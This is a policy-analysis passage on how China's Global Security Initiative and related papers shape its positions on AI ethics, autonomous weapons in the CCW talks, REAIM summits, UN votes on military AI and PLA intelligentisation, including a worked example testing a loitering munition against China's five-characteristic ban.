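The newest of the seven documents also covers how governments should manage AI in the most detail. Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented it in Geneva on 16 November 2022 (Xinhua, 2022), at a meeting of the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The setting was slightly odd because most of the paper would apply equally well to civilian uses of AI, such as those in banks or hospitals.

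The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) makes recommendations to governments under four headings:

- **Regulation.** Governments should write ethical rules and laws for AI, make clear who is accountable, and set up ethics reviews. They should plan for worst cases, build early-warning systems, and sort AI systems into categories and tiers so that supervision can differ between them.
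- **Research and development.** Developers should keep AI under human control at all times and avoid using a technology too early if it could have serious consequences. They should make systems more transparent, traceable and predictable, improve the quality of their data, and check data and algorithms for bias.
- **Use.** Governments should evaluate products before people use them, train the people who operate them, and prepare emergency procedures and compensation. They should protect privacy, make it easier for people to withdraw permission to use their data, and let the public take a meaningful part.
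- **International cooperation.** All countries should share the benefits of AI and help write its rules. Governments should oppose "exclusive groups" and malicious attempts to obstruct other countries' technology. Joint research projects should pass an ethics review in each partner's country.

These recommendations are far more specific than the AI clause in the concept paper and, unlike the clause, include human control. But the paper containing them does not define "serious consequences" or give a test for whether a system is under control. Its one prohibition is nearly circular, because governments are to forbid uses of AI that break laws, regulations, ethics or standards. Each government is also to build an ethical system suited to its own national conditions. A government could therefore follow the paper whether it permits or forbids police to track people by their faces.

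The ethics paper's recommendations never mention the GSI, although Xi had announced it seven months earlier. They use the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind", an older slogan of Chinese diplomacy. The GSI incorporated the paper in February 2023, but there is little sign that the initiative shaped the paper's contents.

### What the 2025 white papers added

China returned to these subjects in two white papers in 2025. In the first, on national security, the State Council Information Office warned that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" that could reshape international security. Unlike the concept paper, this white paper also covered domestic measures. The office said China had built a system to regulate and assess AI, and was speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles. The English text calls the goal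 "AI safety and security", but the Chinese uses the single word *anquan* for both, so the longer English phrase is not evidence of a new concern.

The white paper's chapter on the GSI includes a passage on emerging fields, and the part on AI is mostly about access. China wants an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, without "walls" or decoupling. It takes credit for a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and for a group of friendly states that promotes the same cause. The domestic chapters discuss the possible harms of AI more than the GSI chapter does.

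The most concrete measure in the passage is a ban that China says it has imposed on exporting any civilian drone for military purposes. Elsewhere in the white paper, the office condemns the abuse of export controls. The two positions are compatible only if China can explain why its own controls are not abuse. The principle of indivisible security raises the same problem for computer chips.

The arms control white paper followed on 27 November 2025. It was China's first on the subject since 2005 (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). China's State Council Information Office gave military uses of AI their own section, prompted by drone swarms, "intelligent" weapon platforms and AI-assisted systems in recent wars. The section goes beyond the 2023 clause in several ways. People must bear final responsibility, weapons must stay under human control "to prevent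 unauthorized actions", and military AI must comply with the laws of war. China also promises not to enter an AI arms race, and calls for quality control, plans for responding to risks, and steps against the spread of the technology.

The phrase about unauthorized actions comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it concerns weapons that act without orders, not the wider fear that people might lose control of a very capable AI system. The AI section still contains no threshold and no outside inspector. Its proposal for an international body has barely changed. The 2023 mechanism "with broad participation" is now "universally inclusive", and the proposal still calls for rules based on broad consensus.

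In the section on chemical weapons, the office adds that AI is making dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, a more prominent concern. It mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The concept paper had listed AI and weapons of mass destruction under separate priorities.

In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), an April submission to the UN on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, but didn't define the levels. The ministry also urged major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or undermine the legitimate security interests of others. This applies indivisible security directly to AI, though the ministry didn't name the GSI. It repeated the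 four adjectives from 2014 and cited the 2021 position paper and its own *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which uses the same adjectives.

### New texts and a newer label in 2026

China published a white paper on global governance on 17 June 2026. Its main subject is the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's 2025 programme. The Spanish version, *Libro Blanco sobre Gobernanza Global del Gobierno Chino* (State Council Information Office, 2026), lists the misuse of AI among the world's growing security risks and describes governance as weak in AI, cyberspace and outer space. Wang reported in *The white paper making China's case for new rules* that Beijing wants the UN to keep the central role in governing these fields. According to a China Daily summary, the white paper credits the GSI with contributing to peace and stability.

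Chinese diplomats have begun to cite the newer Global Governance Initiative when discussing AI as well. On 15 June 2026 Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on military AI that the initiative offered guidance for governing emerging technologies, according to Fudan University (2026). Citing the GSI would have been natural, since military AI is a security subject.

Two texts from July 2026 are more specific about AI than the 2023 concept paper, which describes AI's dangers only as "potential security risks". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) warns that AI makes it easier to start cyberattacks and conflicts between countries, and puts critical infrastructure in greater danger.

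The other text, an action plan on AI ethics, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for countries to apply ethical governance throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks by category and tier. Both ideas closely resemble ones in the 2022 ethics paper. Xinhua placed the plan within the UN's Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact, two agreements from 2024, and named China's industry ministry among the bodies that guided it.

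### Repackaging and its effects

The technology clauses support the view that the GSI repackages older policy. Hoang and Zha disagree about the initiative's merits, but both found little new in its six commitments, and the dates support the same conclusion about the technology priorities. The later white papers also repeat a good deal. Clarke (2025), in a commentary for the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, quotes the arms control white paper's aim to "restate" China's commitment to peace and security. The Global Governance Initiative reuses ideas too. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put sovereign equality first among that initiative's core concepts, and the GSI had already included it under its second commitment.

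Other analysts think that gathering old positions under one title can itself have effects. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Promotes New World Order* argues that the 2026 white paper reveals a plan to displace the United States and the West in the international system by winning the support of developing countries. It links the document to China's wish to shape the rules for AI, cyberspace and outer space. Hope similarly reads the 2025 national security white paper as promoting the Communist Party's ideas about security to the rest of the world. Both analyses are about white papers, but their reasoning also applies to the concept paper.

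A small country that wants good relations with Beijing might sign a joint statement welcoming the GSI. Its diplomats would not negotiate over priority 15 and may never have read it. China would then count the country as a supporter. When the UN later discusses AI, Chinese diplomats could present rules "based on extensive consensus" as something most of the world already supports. China would have used the GSI to win backing for an AI policy that it had never put to those governments separately.

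This is plausible, but the number of endorsements is poor evidence for it, since a government can welcome the GSI because of peacekeeping or trade and have no opinion about AI. It would be better evidence if a country changed its vote or its own rules on a technology after endorsing the initiative, especially if it had resisted the same Chinese proposal before.

A package could also change what China does. Once Xi has publicly backed a programme, ministries have a reason to report progress under it, and an old proposal may get staff and attention that it would otherwise have lost. The national security white paper is consistent with this, since it lists China's work on data, AI, drones and space as ways of carrying out the GSI, but listing work this way takes little effort. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment on the 2026 white paper, describes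 a balance between global ambition and financial restraint, and raises the question of whether China will commit enough resources.

The newer Global Governance Initiative makes any effect of the GSI harder to isolate. China says that almost 160 countries and international organisations support the newer initiative and that more than 60 countries have joined its "Group of Friends". A government that backs a Chinese proposal on AI today may have endorsed both initiatives, and Chinese officials can credit either one.

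## Autonomous weapons in the Geneva treaty talks

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss them in Geneva under the CCW, the conventional weapons treaty, whose 128 parties include China, Russia and the United States. The treaty covers particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs, in separate agreements called protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. China set out a position in Geneva in 2016, more than five years before Xi announced the GSI, so its policies before and after the initiative can be compared.

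### A binding protocol in 2016, broad principles in 2021

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It considered them incapable of judging proportionality, the legal rule against attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. It also predicted that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. Many governments check whether new weapons are lawful, but the paper argued that these reviews vary from state to state and have no binding force. China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons.

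China's model was the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs.

China wanted states to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is. It asked for a strict definition of the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. Campaigners for a treaty commonly use the second phrase.

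In December 2021 China submitted the position paper that the GSI's AI clause later cited, which covers military AI as a whole. Ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). In the paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and said nobody should use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. The ministry said weapons should comply with the laws of war and remain under human control, and states should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also said humans should bear the final responsibility, so operators need training and governments need ways to hold people accountable.

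The ministry also wanted governments to supervise military AI by tier and category, restrict the military use of AI data, avoid deploying the technology too early and limit its spread. It favoured a "universal international regime" with norms based on broad consensus. The final proposal is partly about trade, since it opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and defends every country's right to technological progress.

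The 2021 paper asks states to keep making AI more secure, reliable and manageable, which assumes that engineers can solve at least some of the problems China had raised five years before. It does not propose banning any weapon, and it drops both the earlier call for a binding protocol and the earlier doubts about whether machines can apply the laws of war.

### Five tests for an unacceptable weapon

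China returned to the idea of a ban in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), dated 9 August, less than four months after Xi's speech. It proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal, meaning that it carries a sufficient explosive charge or other means of killing.
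2. It is autonomous, meaning that no human intervenes in or controls it during the entire process of carrying out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It evolves. By interacting with its surroundings, it learns on its own and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggested that states consider a legal ban, again on the model of blinding lasers, for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon with only four would fall outside the ban. China described the list as open, but adding a sixth required characteristic would narrow the ban further. It also admitted that autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria. China had offered the same five characteristics as a definition of autonomous weapons in 2018, before it launched the GSI.

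Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons. This differs sharply from China's position in 2016, when it argued that national reviews could not deal with the problem because they varied between countries and were not binding.

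### A drone with an abort command

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an operator marks out a search area and tells the drone to look for air-defence radars. After launch it chooses a radar and attacks without asking for approval, but the operator can send an abort command until the last few seconds. China's five tests give the following results:

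| Test | Does the drone meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | It carries an explosive warhead. |
| Autonomy | Probably not | The operator can intervene throughout the flight, but may never do so. |
| Impossible to stop | No | The abort command works until the last few seconds. |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | It looks for one kind of target in one area. |
| Evolution | No | Its software stays the same during the flight. |

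The abort command alone is enough to keep the drone outside the ban. But if an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer stop the attack. China's paper does not explain whether the ability to abort is judged by a weapon's design or by how it works in battle.

If the manufacturer removed the abort command and the operator had no contact with the drone after launch, the drone would arguably meet the first three tests. The ban would still not cover it, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. It wouldn't be "acceptable" either, since nobody could suspend it. The paper has no rule for a weapon that fits neither of China's two categories.

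The fourth test adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. It could also fail to cover a drone whose software mistakes a school bus for a radar truck in one attack out of ten. Such a drone is dangerously unreliable, but it does not kill regardless of the target. The fifth test narrows the ban even more, because few commanders would want a weapon that develops in ways they did not expect. A government could therefore accept China's ban without giving up any weapon it was likely to buy.

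The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, drafted a broader description in its *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The radar-hunting drone fits that description whenever its operator lets it proceed, but the description only determines which weapons the group is discussing and does not ban them.

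*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A drone might remain legal while it targeted radars, but Türk's rule would forbid it if its operator set it to target soldiers, whether or not it had an abort command.

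### Arguments over a narrow ban

China argued for a narrow definition because much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would raise more objections and make agreement harder. It also argued that the CCW was never meant to ban all conventional weapons, and that autonomy can be harmless, as in a reconnaissance drone that flies itself but doesn't attack. China warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

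Some of this is persuasive. A warship may rely on an automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would forbid the gun, although the gun threatens few civilians. China's proposal to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and those aimed at equipment from those aimed at people, would help avoid this. But states could keep the gun legal without adopting all five tests, since Türk's rule against targeting people would also allow it.

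Russia and the United States object in principle to new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which weakens the argument that a narrow ban would be easier to negotiate. Russia sees no convincing case for any new preventive restriction, and the United States argues that existing law is enough. A narrow ban would still require them to give up less than a broad one, and the blinding laser protocol shows that CCW members can agree to ban one specific kind of weapon.

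In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues against China's definition. He says its five cumulative tests exclude a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing, even though some could fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. He adds that responsibility for an unlawful attack is harder to assign when a weapon is highly autonomous but a person retains some role. China's 2021 principle of human responsibility does not resolve this, because it leaves open whether the commander, the operator or the programmer is responsible.

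The drone example shows that Mako is right about the definition's effect, but it is harder to establish that China chose the definition for that purpose. A country with no autonomous weapons could also prefer a short list of banned ones because it seemed more achievable. Mako notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons for legality. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking whether a weapon that China calls acceptable is under human control.

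### A treaty "when the conditions are mature"

In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules would cover. China had used almost the same formula in 2024, according to the Lieber Institute.

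This is more cautious than the 2016 paper, though not a complete reversal. In 2016 China also wanted a definition first, but it did not say that negotiations on a protocol should wait until conditions were mature. It has not explained what would make conditions mature or who would decide. Because the talks work by consensus, any government that does not want a treaty can say that conditions are not mature.

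China's choice is clearer in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over objections. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted on a resolution that called for the expert group to complete its work before the CCW's review conference a year later. Mako describes it as a call for urgent action on a binding instrument. The resolution received 156 votes in favour, with the United States and Russia voting against and China abstaining. In a statement to the same committee, published eight days earlier, China supported a treaty in principle but wanted agreement on definitions first and considered the CCW the most appropriate forum, which may explain its abstention.

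Support for action grew slightly the following year. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total does not show how China voted.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW in late November, is vaguer than its statement to the First Committee. It supports further discussions in the expert group "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible", but mentions neither a binding instrument nor the five tests. It gives more detail on landmines, including China's support for mine clearance in more than 40 countries since 1998. Forty-four states wanted to move faster. Their *Working paper* (2025), submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, had the support of France, Germany and Pakistan but not China.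 It described the expert group's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### Before the 2026 review conference

The expert group had been working since 2024 on "elements of an instrument", under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. It agreed its final report by consensus at a session that ended on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the results a week later. The United Nations transcript of that session lists a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

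By joining the consensus, China accepted the term "human judgement", which it had dismissed as vague in 2016. This is a real change, but it commits China to little because the report is not binding. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

China was not especially active in the group's formal debates. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks, listed 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session, and China was not among them. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil spoke most often. Chinese diplomats may have done more in informal consultations, but the formal record offers little evidence that the GSI has led China to put unusual effort into this subject.

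By September, 76 states supported negotiations starting from the group's text. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership, but the review conference could decide what to do next only by consensus. Governments set out their preferences at a preparatory meeting the week after the expert group finished.

China's fuller statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening session. China supported new rules for emerging technologies and hoped that the expert group's report would lead to a commonly acceptable plan of work. At the later session, it asked for "consensus-based negotiations" to agree on "a mutually acceptable mandate". China did not ask for treaty negotiations, set a deadline or propose its five tests as the basis for a ban.

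The other positions were easier to tell apart:

| Government | New binding rules? | Preferred next step |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes, in a new protocol | Start negotiations |
| France | Supports negotiating an instrument | A mandate to discuss a future instrument |
| China | Yes, when "conditions are mature" | A mandate that all parties can accept |
| United States | No | Five more years of work on a non-binding instrument |
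| Russia | No | Further discussion in the expert group |

European governments asked for different things. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, while Britain emphasised finding a way forward that could keep the consensus and win broad support. Germany had signed the 44-state paper, but at the preparatory meeting it mostly praised the agreement and called for constructive work.

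The United States made its position more specific in a paper of 4 November, which Edwards describes. It argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. China made a milder version of this last point in its 2022 paper, which expressed the hope that military AI would reduce casualties and protect civilians.

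### The November outcome

The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended on 21 November, a day late. Governments agreed to work until 2028 on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but Russian opposition weakened the agreement. It contains no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, and governments have not yet decided whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding.

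The United States had wanted five years and got two, and Austria did not get the treaty negotiations it wanted. China got what it had asked for in September, but almost any mandate that won consensus would have met that request, so the outcome is no evidence that China influenced the conference.

China's position may have helped it avoid blame. Activists criticised Russia and the United States in particular. Before the conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots estimated that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, and named the United States, Israel and Russia. China supports such an instrument in principle, so it is not an open opponent. But it is waiting for conditions to mature, and the open opponents can prevent that from happening.

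### Legitimate defence, balance and consensus

The 2022 working paper contains the clearest link between the GSI and China's policy on autonomous weapons. Its first paragraph encourages all countries to implement the initiative. But most of the proposals that follow are older. The blinding laser model comes from 2016, the five characteristics from 2018, and tiered regulation and the ability to suspend weapons from 2021. The 2021 paper had already used the four adjectives from Xi's 2014 security concept.

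Chinese diplomats have since begun citing a different initiative. In October 2025 they told the First Committee that conventional arms control was a key area for implementing the GSI. In a *Working Paper* (2025) on explosive remnants of war, dated 18 November, China also promised to implement the GSI. But its paper that discussed autonomous weapons, dated 27 November, cited the Global Governance Initiative, as did China at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. China's position changed little when it cited a different initiative, which suggests that neither initiative produced that position.

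The GSI's security ideas nonetheless appear in China's arguments. The 2022 paper asks countries to balance "legitimate defense development" against humanitarian concerns and to respect all parties' security needs. The 2025 paper seeks a similar balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". Indivisible security treats a neighbour's legitimate concerns as a reason for restraint, whereas the CCW papers treat a state's own legitimate defence mainly as a reason not to ban too much. Neither they nor the concept paper explains how to weigh one state's fears against another's defence. China asks states to keep their defence policies "defensive in nature", but a loitering munition that destroys radars could protect a country from attack or clear the way for an invasion.

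Russia used similar language at the September meeting, saying that the CCW should strike a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and states' "legitimate defense interests" and make decisions by consensus. Russia used the argument to oppose new restrictions, while China combined a similar one with support for an eventual treaty, so a government's policy is hard to predict from this language alone.

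China presents consensus as a way to give all countries an equal part in the talks, and it promises developing countries a greater voice through the GSI. Many developing countries have made stronger demands on autonomous weapons than China has. The African Group supports a binding instrument and called the expert group's text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Sri Lanka said consensus should not be an obstacle to progress, and Panama complained that governments were using it as a veto. The consensus rule China defends gives these countries a say, but it also lets a few military powers block the treaty these countries want.

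## Other military uses of AI

Armies mostly use AI for tasks other than operating weapons, such as sorting satellite images, predicting engine failures, planning supply routes and choosing targets. The laws of war cover any attack that results, but governments are not negotiating a treaty on these uses. They have discussed them at three summits outside the UN and, since 2024, in the General Assembly, but the resulting texts are not legally binding.

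Suppose a program at an air force headquarters combines satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video, and lists forty vehicles as probable missile launchers. An officer has one minute to check each before aircraft attack. The program is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer approves every strike. But the officer may not know why it picked a particular vehicle, and under pressure will probably approve most of the list. Human control here depends on the officer's time, information and training, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect.

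### Three summits on responsible use

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, days before China published the GSI concept paper. The first summit produced a short "Call to Action" for governments to use military AI lawfully and write national principles for it. China and the United States endorsed it. RSIS (2026) puts the number of endorsing countries at more than 50.

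The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Its 20 actions covered AI's effects on international peace, its responsible use by armed forces, and future rules. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed it, but China did not. According to the online journal Just Security, China objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. The objection is puzzling because two months later Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control such decisions.

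At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the joint declaration. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the text called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed, and RSIS counted 40 signatories later that month. China's refusal was not the only reason for the low number. The Reuters article *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

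Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, which sets out China's principles but gives no reason for its refusal. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, called on all countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control, and support the UN's role. According to the account, China will "advance military intelligentization", China's term for building AI into the armed forces, without entering an arms race.

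Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, did offer reasons, which Geopolitechs summarises. He argued that "responsible use" was too vague and that the declaration could lock in a Western lead. He wrote that some provisions might contain ideological bias, while China opposed bloc confrontation. He also thought the rules would be very hard to verify. Most candidly, he argued that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it.

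A journalist gave these reasons, and vagueness is the least convincing. China endorsed the 2023 text, which was also vague, and its own proposals ask for "prudent and responsible" conduct without defining it. The wish to keep room for development explains the refusal better, and it would apply equally to the United States.

### The 2025 submission

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. The resulting resolution asked governments for their views, and the secretary-general published a first report on military AI in 2025, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

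China contributed the April 2025 submission in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. The ministry begins from "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" and asks governments to act prudently, put people first, use AI for good, adapt their rules as the technology changes, and work through the UN. The details, including human control of "relevant weapon systems", largely repeat the 2021 position paper.

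Only some of these requests relate closely to the security formula. "Common" security is a reason not to undermine other countries' safety, and "cooperative" security is a reason to talk with them. But almost any defence ministry could support training its staff and assessing risks, whatever its view of security.

The submission also leaves out most non-weapon uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, planning software and nuclear command. The ministry's request for human control applies to weapon systems. In the example of the forty vehicles, an air force could meet that request because an officer approves each attack. The ministry's proposals for risk-based testing and staff training are more relevant, since they might show how often the program is wrong and teach officers when to distrust it. But each country would write its own rules according to its "national conditions", and nobody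 outside would check them.

### China's votes at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a second resolution in 2025. Its main addition was three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Dutch representative described a gradual process with no fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it in the First Committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but now feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

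China went along with the resolution. It was not among the five countries that opposed it, did not ask for a separate vote on any paragraph and, unlike Russia, Iran, India and Egypt, did not explain its vote. Russia complained that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use" and gave too much prominence to the REAIM summits. Jin later made a similar complaint about the declaration in A Coruña. If the phrase "responsible use" were China's main objection, China would probably have objected to the resolution too. The forum may explain the difference, since China wants the UN to lead on military AI and has the same formal say in the General Assembly as every other member.

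The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of governments and non-governmental organisations devoted to military AI. China's disarmament ambassador cited the Global Governance Initiative at the talks.

Mexico introduced a separate resolution in 2025 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a government would use to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) explains why using AI in these systems is risky. Developers have little data to train or test AI for a nuclear crisis, so a program that does well in simulations may fail in a real one. An enemy could tamper with the data. A very fast warning could leave leaders less time to think, and officers might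 trust it because a computer's advice seems objective.

The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over all these systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this principle. On 1 December 2025, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

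Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear powers, but those powers disagreed among themselves. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter first. The three Western powers said the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command.

Other Chinese statements suggest two possible obstacles. One is the request to publish policies, since at the same First Committee session China objected to language on nuclear transparency in a Japanese resolution, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The other is scope, since Xi and Biden agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Mexico's text covers the whole command system. A government could keep the Xi-Biden promise and still let AI judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile.

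China's record is therefore mixed:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Did not oppose | Voted against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Abstained | Voted against |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

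China launched the GSI before all five decisions, and its diplomats used the same four adjectives about security in 2025 and 2026. The initiative therefore does little to explain why China endorsed one summit text and refused the next two, but the nuclear wording and the choice of forum explain more.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanisation, a military acquires vehicles, ships and aircraft. In the second, informatisation, it connects them through networks, so that a ship can fire at a target an aircraft has found. In the third, intelligentisation, it adds AI that interprets the information, proposes what to do and controls some of the machines.

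Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation in 2017. In October 2022, six months after he announced the GSI, he told the Communist Party's national congress that China should accelerate the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Jingdong Yuan writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that the PLA wants to advance informatisation and intelligentisation together before its centenary in 2027, with 2035 as the next milestone.

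Speed is one of the main attractions of military AI. Military planners describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. If AI shortens the loop from ten minutes to two, a commander can attack before the enemy has reacted to the previous move. Chinese analysts also hope AI will improve predictions of an opponent's actions and make war games more realistic.

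Chinese writers often call AI a chance to "overtake on the curve", as a driver might pass a faster car at a bend. A military that cannot soon match American aircraft carriers might still gain an advantage if both sides have to learn a new way of fighting.

The doctrine is less precise than these ambitions suggest. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and that definitions of the term remained deliberately vague. This makes it hard to judge the promise of "policy transparency" that China made in A Coruña.

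### What researchers can see of PLA programmes

Yuan finds that the PLA is expanding its use of AI. It uses AI to collect and analyse intelligence. It is developing robot dogs that run on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and autonomous vehicles to support troops in combat. According to a study Yuan quotes, China has also placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world.

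Yuan drew on Chinese journals, press articles and other researchers' studies. These sources can show what the PLA wants and what people have seen or announced, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a system works or how many units have it. A robot dog at an exhibition might be a prototype, and an article about an intelligence program might repeat its developer's claims. The submarine project is a goal that may be many years away.

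A September 2025 CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, cited by Yuan, provides more systematic evidence. It examined notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and their research institutes were still leading suppliers, but the PLA also bought from private companies and civilian universities. This helps explain why foreign governments find it hard to restrict technology for the PLA without affecting civilian firms.

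A procurement notice can show that the PLA agreed to buy something, and from whom. Secret purchases do not appear, so the most sensitive programmes are probably missing. A notice also does not show whether the supplier delivered a working product. A notice for a program that recommends targets probably would not show how long an officer has to reject a recommendation. Researchers therefore cannot use these records to test China's promise of human control.

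Yuan concludes that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap. He attributes this progress to support from the leadership, research funding, cooperation between the army and civilian firms, and continued access to foreign components despite export controls.

### Chinese experts' doubts about military AI

Some Chinese specialists have worried about the same dangers as foreign critics. For his 2024 study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022, then focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the others were by academics at civilian universities or authors without a stated affiliation.

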